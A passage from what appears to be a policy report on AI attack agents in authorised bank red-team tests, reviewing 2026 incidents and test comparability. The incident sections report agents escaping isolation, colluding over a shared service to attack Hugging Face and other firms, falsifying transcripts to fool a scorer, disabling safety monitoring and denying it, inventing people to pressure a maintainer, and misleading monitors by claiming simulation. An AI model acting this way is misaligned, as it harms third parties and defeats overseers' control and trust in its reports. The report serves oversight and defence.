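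The results also do not show that agents are incapable of hiding. AISI did not ask the models to avoid detection, and a model told to do so might behave differently. The 2025 espionage campaign, in which Claude did much of the work inside real organisations, suggests that an agent can operate on defended networks for a time, though under human direction.

A bank that used an agent today would have to find out during the test whether the agent could avoid detection. If the blue team caught it on the first day, the remaining weeks could become a joint exercise with defenders who knew they were under attack.

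## Can an AI agent be kept within the agreed scope on live systems?

A bank that lets testers attack its live systems has to trust them to stay within the agreed scope. With human red teams, this trust rests partly on written rules and partly on the testers themselves. An AI agent can receive the same rules, but in 2026 several agents under test broke into organisations unrelated to the test.

### What the rules assume about the tester

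The scope specification document cannot list every machine the testers will find. A tester who finds an unlisted server has to work out whether it was meant to be in scope.

Testers also have to interpret which actions are forbidden. EU rules ban "uncontrolled" changes, so testers have to judge beforehand whether a change could get out of control.

The control team can halt a test only if it learns of a problem, and testers have contact points to call when they are unsure. These work because people notice their own doubt and would rather make an awkward phone call than cause an outage. An AI agent will call only if its harness gives it a way to do so and it treats doubt as a reason to stop.

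The clean-up at the end depends on complete and honest records.

The limit on attacking outsiders' systems leaves the least room for error. A bank can consent to an attack on its own systems but not on another company's. If a test includes a supplier, Article 26 of DORA requires the bank to secure the supplier's participation and leaves the bank fully responsible. Testers therefore have to recognise whose machine they are on, which can be difficult because banks share cloud providers with other companies, and the machine at the next network address may belong to another customer.

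### Test agents that broke into real organisations

The 2026 incidents happened while AI developers and government testers were measuring how well models could hack with safeguards switched off. None happened in a threat-led test of a bank.

The best documented case is the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was running a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who work at the AI risk research organisations METR and Redwood Research, reconstructed the agents' behaviour from OpenAI's records. They found that OpenAI had told each agent to use only the specified flaw and had warned that any other approach would fail.

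OpenAI had also isolated the agents from the internet and from one another, but they got around the isolation through a shared internal service that supplied software. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on that service, and some 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were mainly looking for clues to how OpenAI scored the benchmark, so that they could cheat.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained the equivalent of administrator rights over a group of connected machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data were affected. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its agents until 20 July, after an alert on its own systems.

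OpenAI had missed a chance to intervene on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert about an earlier run of the same benchmark and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the shared service and took it offline. OpenAI blocked the routes it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet the next day.

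After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases in July, and a longer assessment in September added a fourth. All four happened in exercises built by Irregular, which also measured GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills. Anthropic gave Claude a fictional target and a flag to find, and told it that it had no internet access. The instructions did not state which systems were in scope. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the exercises did have internet access.

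| Model | What went wrong in the run | What it reached | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its own target unreachable, and the command for giving up did not work | An outside organisation's machine, several passwords and one person's personal information | It used up its computing budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag, then came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | User records and private chats; it also deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
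| Claude Mythos 5 | It published malicious software in a public repository, hoping that the fictional company would install it | 15 outside systems, and through one of them a security company's live database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The exercise shut down its target after 24 hours, and it went looking for a replacement | Systems of unrelated organisations | It recognised a real company and stopped |

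Neither of the first two victims Anthropic contacted had noticed anything. Anthropic did not find the early Opus 4.6 case, which dates from January, until August. By September, it had scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, the step-by-step records of what its models did, and found no other case as severe.

Irregular was also involved in the Meta and Google cases. Meta's model, Muse Spark, broke into one other company. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes this to a configuration error that gave the model internet access. A Meta spokesperson, quoted on the software developer Willison's weblog (2026), blamed Irregular for the error. Meta promised a full retrospective (Fortune, 2026). Google's Gemini model got into three companies' systems in May, also in a test run by Irregular (Willison, 2026). Google did not confirm this until September. Neither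 developer appears to have published what it told its model or how it discovered the break-in.

The last case happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), during the 122 test runs in which some agents acted against real people. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. It had not told them what they must not do online, as the law firm Pinsent Masons also notes. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution.

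In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions. In the worst sequence, an agent invented several people and used them to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned action, and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, and the other five models in none.

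### Errors of set-up and agents that went beyond their task

In the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, people had left a connection open by mistake. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been sealed off as intended. In OpenAI's case, the agents got past the isolation and went against their instructions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and joined it anyway.

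The AISI case lies between these. As Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped. They also broke no explicit rule. But they invented people to deceive a stranger, and a human tester would not have needed a rule against that.

In July, Anthropic called its own cases closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude had reason to think that everything it encountered was part of the exercise. In September it withdrew much of that explanation and faulted the models for tending to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and for continuing to pursue the task even when this could do harm.

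Mythos 5 wrote throughout its run that the internet around it was a simulation, and it clearly labelled only about 1% of the evidence as real. When Anthropic showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. When researchers paused its run and asked whether it was authorised, it usually said yes, but when they asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that it had no authorisation.

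Both faults matter for the rules that protect outsiders. A tester that never doubts it is in the right place has little reason to use a contact point.

Better engineering can prevent set-up errors in a laboratory. But a bank's live network normally has open connections, because the bank exchanges data with customers, suppliers and other banks all day. Cutting those connections during a test would interrupt the services the bank is trying to protect. The AISI case, in which the agent was deliberately given internet access, therefore resembles a threat-led test more closely than the other cases do. In that case, only the agent's own restraint could have kept it out of third parties' systems.

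### Agents that get stuck

Many of these agents strayed when they could not complete their task as intended. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they could work longer. In three of Anthropic's four cases, the agent had lost its target or could not find the flag.

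A well-defended bank can leave testers stuck, often for weeks. Human testers try other routes and, when they run out, ask for a leg-up. An agent trained to persist may keep trying routes without ever asking for one.

Some evidence suggests that agents will stop if they have a proper way to do so. Anthropic replayed the research model's run and added only an option to end a broken task for a good reason, without penalty. The model used it every time, within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but its command did not work. A working way to ask for help might have prevented that break-in, although nobody has tested one over a twelve-week attack.

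### Telling an agent its limits

In July, Anthropic thought that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Its later experiments only partly support this. Researchers replayed Mythos 5's run from points close to its harmful actions and inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. Without a reminder, it never stopped.

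Opus 4.7 was less likely to act against the real company when told that this was not permitted. Without such a statement, it did so in about 69% of replays, and evidence that the company was genuine hardly changed this. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and a direct ban from the operator cut it to zero. This is encouraging for banks, which can state explicitly what is permitted. But the replays started in the middle of runs that had already gone wrong, and Anthropic used another model to simulate some of the responses from outside systems.

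OpenAI's case is a warning against relying on instructions alone. Its agents had an explicit limit from the start and spent days trying to make it look as though they had stayed within it.

Newer models behave better but not reliably. Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because Anthropic designed the simulation to provoke bad behaviour. The two newer models also took severely harmful actions only when they had concluded that the setting was fake.

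### Published safeguards and how far anyone has tested them

Since instructions can fail, authorities also want technical limits, such as the logs, access limits, human approvals and stop mechanisms that Crisanto and colleagues recommend.

*Frontier and agentic AI*, a report by Dubai's financial regulator (DFSA) and a research initiative called C:\>DIR, advises firms to look at the whole deployed system, including its access and authority. It also advises them to check that they control outcomes as well as permitted actions. An agent with permission to read files might end up with a copy of the customer list just by reading files. The report is not regulatory guidance and creates no requirements.

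The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* series includes an article on harness engineering, which covers how to apply frontier AI to cyber defence in a controlled and usable way. A red team's harness must also permit attacks on some machines while preventing them on others.

The incidents tested several of these safeguards in public, mostly by accident.

| Safeguard | Public evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
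| Activity logs | Outside investigators used OpenAI's records to reconstruct the July attack | They recovered most of the activity, but agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts |
| Limits on tools and data | OpenAI's isolation of its test agents | It failed; OpenAI has described stronger controls but published no test of them |
| Automatic blocking | Anthropic replayed three of its incidents through its filters | A filter that checks each action would have stopped two of the three |
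| Human approval | No public test in an attack on live systems | Unknown |
| Reliable stop | The responses of AISI and OpenAI | AISI needed an hour after the alert; OpenAI needed days to shut down every copy of the models involved |

The falsified log entries were small experiments and easy to spot. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people, but Wijk and colleagues could not rule out subtler changes. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may concern different records, but a control team would want to know which records an agent could reach.

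The logs were also difficult to read. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and spent roughly $400,000 of computing credits over six days. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, although copies of it had taken part in the attack. The investigators warn that it made mistakes and may have presented the agents too charitably.

Automated monitors can also be misled. Anthropic's offline monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's claims that it was in a simulation. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning from the transcripts, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

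An agent may also interfere with the monitoring. On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI suggested the agents might have been too persistent but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. A bank could not rely on any log or alarm that the agent had permission to change.

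The most effective filters are hard to use in a red team. Those on Anthropic's public models would have blocked all three incidents, but they flagged more than 40% of the model's turns in each run, including many in the permitted part of the exercise. They react to hacking in general, so they would also block an authorised attack. Claude Code's filter, which checks each action, blocked only 7% of the research model's actions, probably because the model's attack looked like an ordinary exercise. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in replays, but Anthropic already knew from the incidents what to look for when it built them.

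OpenAI reports that its public harness and instructions can cut the rate at which agents attack outside systems by more than 99%. This result is preliminary and comes from simulations. The instructions also discourage harmful actions in general, so they might make a model a poor attacker.

OpenAI halted the benchmark soon after its 19 July alert. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved, but on 29 July it found another copy running. It is now building tools to halt tests quickly across the company. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill introduced on 23 July that would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems.

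Stopping an agent does not remove the keys and accounts it has left behind. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found secret keys that the earlier agents had left in the shared service, and used them to regain administrator rights. OpenAI had to rebuild part of its infrastructure and remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created. In AISI's tests, too, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had set up. If several agents attacked a bank one after another, a clean-up at the end of the twelve weeks would come too late to stop later agents from using what earlier ones had left.

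### Harm inside the scope

An agent can also do damage without leaving the scope. In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled a machine it was allowed to attack. OpenAI's agents brought down the shared service through the volume of their activity. At a bank, an agent might similarly crash a payment gateway at the end of the month by sending it too many requests. The ban on deliberate interruption might not cover such cases, since neither Claude nor OpenAI's agents seem to have intended an outage.

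Customers' data are at risk too. A human tester who needs to prove access to a database can read one marked file and stop. Opus 4.7 needed only one user's name but downloaded every user's email address and read private chat histories. At Hugging Face, an agent copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one. If a tester's agent did this with a bank's account records, the test itself would cause a real data breach.

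Everything an agent sends to the model's host stays in the transcripts, and more people read them if something goes wrong. When Anthropic investigated its incidents, it gave METR wide access to the transcripts but withheld most of them from the public to protect the organisations affected. These were Anthropic's own tests, and a testing company could negotiate stricter terms for storage and access. But the log a bank uses to check what an agent did also holds a copy of the bank's secrets, so the bank has to protect it.

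### Who would be liable

No court or financial regulator appears to have decided who pays when an AI agent goes outside the agreed scope of an authorised test, though existing rules partly cover the question.

The bank is responsible to its supervisor for the test. It could claim against the testing company, whose compulsory insurance has to cover negligence. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, so a court would ask what precautions it took against agent behaviour it could have foreseen. The company could argue that nobody expected an agent to attack a third party's systems, but that argument is much weaker than it was before July 2026.

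The testing company might in turn blame the model's developer or the supplier of the harness, and the outcome would depend largely on their contracts. After the incidents, Anthropic wrote that it was treating the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", while Meta publicly named Irregular as the source of the error.

The rules on personal data are clearer. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a bank is normally the controller of its customers' data, and a testing company that handles the data for it is a processor. The processor is liable for damage if it acts outside the bank's lawful instructions, and letting an agent copy records that the test did not need would probably count. If the model's host also processes the data for the testing company, the bank has to authorise this in writing beforehand.

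Outsiders are in the weakest position because they have no contract with anyone involved in the test. They could sue for negligence, but only if they learned what had happened, and Anthropic's victims did not know until Anthropic told them. Criminal law fits these cases poorly. The UK's Computer Misuse Act, for example, punishes unauthorised access only if the person knows it is unauthorised, and a tester whose agent strayed overnight might not know.

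In a letter about the Meta case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for US federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose incidents, and warned that a more capable model could compromise financial systems. The proposals concern developers' evaluations of frontier models, so they might not cover a red team hired by a bank.

### Human testers make mistakes too

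Supporters of agents can reply that human testers also crash systems, misread the scope and forget to remove their tools. The authorities don't appear to publish how often this happens in TIBER-EU or CBEST tests, so nobody can compare the human error rate with that of agents.

People also made many of the mistakes in the 2026 incidents, such as leaving connections open, writing faulty instructions and dismissing an alert. An agent can at least be tested repeatedly beforehand. Anthropic could run the same scenario 150 times and count the failures, which no bank could do with a human team. Even after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI advised organisations to use their own red-team agents continuously to check their defences.

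Agents' mistakes are less independent of one another than people's. Opus 4.7 mistook the same real company for the target in all four of its runs. During the attack at Hugging Face, more than 90% of the agents active on the message board joined in. A human tester with doubts can ask a colleague, who may say no, but OpenAI's agents asked one another, and some pressured others to carry out risky experiments.

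Human testers also risk their careers if they go beyond the agreed scope, and they have to stop to sleep. Each run by Anthropic's agents lasted 10 to 34 hours, and nobody was watching closely enough to step in.

Close supervision is possible over a short run, as it was for the 16 hours of the university study by Lin and colleagues. Watching an agent around the clock for the twelve weeks of a DORA test would take 252 eight-hour shifts, and everyone on duty, including at night, would have to know the bank well enough to recognise a machine that did not belong to it.

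## Can results be compared between institutions?

A supervisor who oversees thirty banks might want to know which bank's defences an intruder could get through most easily. Today's threat-led tests reveal each bank's own weaknesses, but they differ too much from bank to bank to allow that comparison. AI agents seem to offer a remedy, because copies of the same software could test all thirty, which no single human team could do.

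### Why today's tests are hard to compare

Suppose testers captured two of three flags at Bank A and one of three at Bank B. At Bank A they imitated a state-backed spying group, covered eight important functions and received a laptop in the sixth week. At Bank B a different company imitated a ransom gang, covered three functions and received a description of the payment system before it started. Bank B has the better score, but the tests differed too much to show which bank is safer.

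The ECB intends much of this variation, because it wants each test to reflect the threats a particular institution faces. The control team lead also considers past scenarios when choosing new ones, and the institution decides how much to tell the testers about its systems. Testers may depart from their plan, so even two teams attacking the same bank would probably take different routes.

### What TIBER-EU makes uniform

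The ECB created the framework partly because it feared that countries would develop incompatible schemes with inconsistent results. The framework standardises how tests are run but leaves most of their content open.

| Part of the test | The same everywhere | Different in each test |
|---|---|---|
| Attack period | At least 12 weeks | Any extra time |
| Scenarios | At least three, covering availability, integrity and confidentiality | The attackers and their methods |
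| Flags | At least one for each system in scope | What the testers have to reach |
| Testers | Minimum experience and qualifications | The people and their skills |
| Leg-ups | Approval and a written log | How much help, and when |
| Result | Set reports and an attestation | What the testers found; nobody gives a score |

The common process lets authorities in different countries accept the same test, which the ECB calls mutual recognition. Without this recognition, a bank operating in Germany, Italy and the Netherlands might have to undergo three tests. National versions of the framework, such as TIBER-DE and TIBER-NL, may add local details but must keep the mandatory requirements. A central team hosted by the ECB checks that they do.

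In a cross-border test, the authorities choose one authority to lead. The others can take part, observe or stay out. An observing authority receives at least the scope document, the test summary, the remediation plan and the attestation. If an authority stayed out but agreed with the others to share results, the bank sends it the summary, the plan and the attestation. If the test manager invalidates a test, it gets no attestation, so other countries do not recognise it.

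A second authority therefore learns that the bank was properly tested and what the test found, but it gets no scale for comparing the bank with others.

### One attacker for every institution

A regulator could test every bank using an AI attack agent with the same model, harness, instructions and budget. If the agent reached the payment system at one bank and not at another, the difference would be more likely to come from the banks. No authority appears to have tried this.

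AISI has experience with the reverse problem, comparing different models on the same tasks. For *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, its researchers limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task and used a simple harness so that they could compare results over time. They acknowledge that this understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that the researchers could not calculate the measure they wanted.

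A regulator could not rank banks using an AI agent that captured every flag at every bank, or one that captured none. The same problem arises when researchers use practice networks to compare agents. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 captured all five flags on a small practice network in 77 minutes, and concludes that small, fixed networks of this kind do little to separate the strongest agents.

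The targets would also have to be similar. If one bank placed its flag on an isolated settlement system and another placed it on an office server, the same agent would face two different tasks.

### Settings that change the result

**Model version.** Developers can change a model without changing its name. In AISI's tests, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview did better than the one tested weeks earlier. But according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. If a developer updated the model between two banks' tests, the second bank could look stronger or weaker for that reason alone.

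Even published results sometimes differ on the score and on which model was tested. In spring 2026, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* reported that GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's range "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 runs. AISI later reported 3 of 10. Crisanto and colleagues attribute the 3 of 10 to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to be more permissive on security work.

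**Harness.** Some changes to the harness matter much less than others. AI safety institutes and other public bodies from nine jurisdictions jointly tested two openly released models on hacking puzzles (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). Rewording the instructions or removing one of the basic tools made no significant difference to the overall success rate. But temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, clearly affected one model and barely affected the other.

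Without the tool, one model used about 120 times as many tokens on one set of puzzles, so under a tight spending limit this otherwise harmless change could have caused a failure.

**Token limit.** AISI found that no model could complete "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. A regulator that set the limit at 20 million would have concluded that the network was safe from every model AISI tested. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on its ranges and found that performance rose with token use, with no sign of levelling off.

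Setting the limit in money creates another problem, because models differ in price. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) raised the budget for each task from $5 to $10, and the success rate of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 11.0% to 19.2%. This model costs more per token than the others tested, and more than half of its runs stopped early at the cost limit. It did poorly on a small budget but could achieve the best results on a large one. Giving every bank the same budget could also favour large banks, since an agent might spend most of it mapping a bigger network.

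A higher token limit does not help every model. When Seah and colleagues doubled the limit for their weaker models from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, it made almost no difference.

Safeguards vary between models and between customers. According to OpenAI's *path to astra*, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk. Two testing companies could therefore use the same model and have attack agents that refuse different requests.

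**Starting access.** A setup error on AISI's Zero Energy range gave the models what Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) calls a head start. Threat-led tests include a head start deliberately, and its size varies from test to test. Giving the agent a standard employee's laptop at every bank would reduce this variation but not remove it, because standard employees can open more systems at some banks than at others.

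Technical faults can also distort a comparison. In the joint exercise, a keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The instructions for one puzzle gave the wrong file name, which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, 8 of 10 runs by Claude Opus 4.5 on a larger network ended early because of dropped connections or stalled tools.

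Researchers have to decide how to count runs that break down or end in a refusal. *RangeFactory* (2026), a benchmark of simulated networks, repeated runs that broke down for technical reasons but counted refusals as failures. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra's score is either 11 out of 12 or 11 out of 11, depending on whether the run stopped by an infrastructure fault is counted. If a regulator had no rule for this, a bank with an unreliable connection could appear well defended because interrupted runs might be counted as failed attacks.

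### How much of a result is chance

An agent's results can vary between attempts even when its settings stay the same. Seah and colleagues tested two models on 79 puzzles, giving each model ten attempts per puzzle. One model solved 45 of the puzzles in some attempts but not in others, and the other model did so with 39. A single attempt at any of these puzzles would have been a poor guide to what the model could do.

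GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run on Zero Energy, but its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, about a third of its median time of 15.4 hours. A bank that needed eight hours to shut out an intruder might have stopped the agent in one run but not in another.

Studies of agents doing other work show the same problem. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared six pairings of a coding agent and a model, running each 52 times. On a measure of prediction accuracy, the averages of the best and worst pairings differed by 0.0095, which is less than the typical spread between runs of a single pairing (a standard deviation of 0.0107). In *When Agents Fail* (2026), scores varied across four runs in all 76 combinations of agent, model and task set. The gap between the best run and the average reached 19.4 percentage points on one set of programming tasks.

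#### Is 6 out of 10 better than 3 out of 10?

On "The Last Ones", the newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With ten attempts each, a difference this large could easily be due to chance.

If the two models were equally good, luck would have decided how their combined 9 successes in 20 attempts were split between them. There are 167,960 ways to choose which 9 of the 20 attempts succeed. In 105,840 of them, one model gets five successes and the other four. In the remaining 62,120, or 37%, the gap is at least as large as the one AISI saw. This calculation, called Fisher's exact test, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.37. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they call a difference real.

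Ten attempts with each model are too few to tell whether the models are equally successful. If the true success rates were 60% and 30%, researchers would need 40 to 50 attempts with each model for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

The older version of Mythos Preview also scored 3 of 10, so the same arithmetic applies to the newer version's improvement over it. AISI had other evidence of that improvement, since the newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before.

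#### What three failures prove

Suppose an agent attacks a bank three times and fails each time. An agent with a true success rate of 63% would fail three times in a row about 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37). At 95% confidence, three failures are therefore compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%. Ten failures in a row lower that limit to about 26%.

| Failures in a row, with no success | Highest true success rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
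|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

A regulator that ran an attack agent only once against each bank would learn very little from differences in the results. If two banks had identical defences and the agent had a 50% chance of breaking into each, it would break into exactly one of them half the time, making two equally defended banks look different.

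Computing for 45 runs would cost only about $7,600, at the median price of $168 for a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy. But the calculations above assume that each attempt is independent of the others, and a live bank cannot offer 45 identical attempts. Defenders who caught the agent once would be watching for it the next time, and the bank might have repaired the weakness the agent used. A replica could be reset after every run, but its scores would not reflect the forgotten servers and tired staff that make a live test worthwhile.

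### Unequal access to the strongest models

A common EU test would also need a model that testers in every member state could use. In 2026, developers and the US government repeatedly changed who could use the strongest models. Crisanto and colleagues give the dates of these changes.

| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing |
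| 2 June | Anthropic extends the programme to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to selected defenders |
| 12 June | A US export control directive leads Anthropic to cut off both models for foreign users |
| 26 June | OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it has shared with the US government |
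| 1 July | The US government lifts the export control |

The US government was concerned that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find software flaws. While its directive was in force, the government let about 100 vetted US organisations, including banks, use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the directive after Anthropic added a safeguard against that method.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, warned in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that access to such models "cannot be assumed", because most of the developers are outside the EU and other governments may restrict exports. The only prominent developer based in the EU is the French company Mistral. The ESRB's note, published in July, treats the June directive as still in force, but its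 warning also covers future models.

Access was uneven within the EU as well. The ESRB notes that the restricted programmes first served mainly US institutions and that their later expansion did not reach every member state. Crisanto and colleagues list seven of the EU's 27 members among the countries added to Project Glasswing.

If each country's testers used the best model they could get, a bank in a country with access to better models might face a stronger attacker than a bank elsewhere, and could get a worse result despite having better defences.

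Results would also depend on when a test began. If a bank in Spain had started a twelve-week simulated attack on 9 June with an agent built on Fable 5, it would have lost the agent after three days and got it back nineteen days later with a new safeguard. A bank that started on 2 July would have been tested with the changed model throughout.

An open-weight model would make results easier to compare, because testers in all 27 countries could download the same files and no developer could update or withdraw their copies. But such models are less capable than the best closed ones, so every bank would face an easier test. Under DORA's three-year cycle, a bank tested in the third year would also face a three-year-old model. If the regulator replaced the model, it would give up the comparison with banks tested in the first year.

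### The cost of uniformity

If banks knew that the same agent would test them all, they and their security suppliers could study its methods, tune their alarms to recognise them and close the routes it usually takes. Scores would then rise from year to year even if the banks were no safer against other attackers. Regulators could keep the agent secret, but many people would see its methods, because each bank's defenders go through the attack step by step afterwards.

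A standard attacker would also be a poor fit for a threat-led test, because a clearing house and a retail insurer face different threats. Under the current rules, a uniform attack could be used only as scenario-X, unless threat intelligence happened to support it at every institution.

The most serious drawback of testing every institution with the same agent is that it would miss the same things at each one. When AISI used several leading models to look for weaknesses in a copy of its own research platform, it found that the models had different strengths. Human teams have blind spots too, but different teams are less likely to share them. On the university network, ARTEMIS missed a critical flaw that most of the professionals found. If a regulator had used ARTEMIS to test every bank, each one might have kept such a flaw and still received a good result.

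This matters more in finance because, as the ESRB points out, banks often use the same or very similar technology. A flaw in a widely used product could let attackers into many banks at once. A uniform test that missed such a flaw would not reveal the weaknesses most dangerous to the financial system. Uniform tests would, however, be good at showing which banks had not fixed a known, shared flaw.

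### Who could see the comparison

Authorities keep the results of threat-led tests confidential because a published ranking would show criminals which bank to attack first and could frighten customers of the lowest-ranked bank. The ECB considers the attacking and defending teams' reports highly sensitive and lets test managers ask for versions without details such as machine names. National teams look for common weaknesses across their own tests and may send anonymised findings to the central team at the ECB. The Bank of England's yearly CBEST review also pools findings without naming firms.

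Comparisons between banks would therefore probably stay with the authorities or be published only as averages. Supervisors could still use them to decide which banks need attention, but outside researchers could not check how many runs each bank faced, what help the agent received or whether the differences were larger than chance would produce. A bank that did badly would have the strongest reason to check, but it would see only its own results.

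## Does a test today say anything about stronger models?

Attackers improve between tests, and under DORA a bank can go three years between threat-led tests. An AI agent that attacked it in December 2026 would be several model generations old by December 2029. The remaining value of the old result would depend mostly on whether the agent got in.

If an agent breaks in, the bank has a usable route in, which a stronger attacker can probably take too until the bank closes it. If the agent fails, the test shows only that one model, with one harness and one budget, did not get in during the weeks it had. The next model may find a route that this one was too weak to find.

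### When a break-in stops being informative

The reasoning about break-ins assumes that a stronger model can do everything a weaker one can. This is not strictly true, since newer models do worse than their predecessors on some of AISI's tasks. But this makes little difference to a bank, because criminals can keep using the older model or try several.

A lucky run is a more serious complication. Suppose an agent broke into a bank on its only attempt but would have failed in the next nine. The bank would greatly overestimate the chance that any one attack succeeds. But the fault the agent used would still be real, and a criminal can also make ten attempts.

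Luck matters more when it comes from conditions at the bank. An agent might get through because an administrator left a session open one evening, or because engineers connected an old server for a weekend. Once the session closes or the server is disconnected, even a stronger attacker can't use that route. The bank has still learned about the habit that created the opening.

Once the bank repairs the fault, it knows that one route is closed, but not how many others the agent passed over on its way to the flag. It then knows little more about the next attacker than a bank whose attacker failed.

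The agent's starting point also limits what a test can show. If the testers gave the agent an employee's laptop, a captured flag is evidence of what attackers could do with such a laptop, but not that they could get one.

Attackers with stronger models also need those models to carry out their requests. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, but OpenAI launched it with tighter safeguards on higher-risk hacking help and extra vetting for anyone who wants broader access, according to Thesis9. A criminal with a strong model that keeps refusing requests may do worse than a tester with a weaker model that complies.

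### What a failed attack leaves open

The clearest public example of a failure that soon went out of date is on Zero Energy, AISI's simulated company network with no planted attack route. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI first gave to selected partners on 26 June 2026, failed every attempt. AISI then tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, according to Constantin, and it succeeded every time.

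If Zero Energy had been a real company and its testers had attacked it with GPT-5.6 Sol over the summer, its board would have read in the autumn that the attackers never gained control of the research zone. By mid-November a newer model could take control of it, although the company had done nothing wrong in between.

The failure was not a reliable guide even to what GPT-5.6 Sol itself can do. AISI noted that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, and AISI describes its results on the range as "a floor, not a ceiling" for what models can do. A red team also has a fixed budget and a closing date, while a criminal who runs out of money can come back later.

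AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it to hold for much longer. A bank is unlikely to predict any better how long its own defences will hold.

Much of this applies to human testers as well. If a human team fails after twelve weeks, a better team might still succeed, and so might the same team with another six months.

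If good testers failed to break into a bank, that used to be fair evidence that it would stay secure for some years, because human testers improve slowly. The best human red team of 2029 will probably be only a little better than the best of 2026. But the attackers of 2029 will have the models of 2029, so a failed test is no longer good evidence for that long, even if the bank hires people instead of using an agent.

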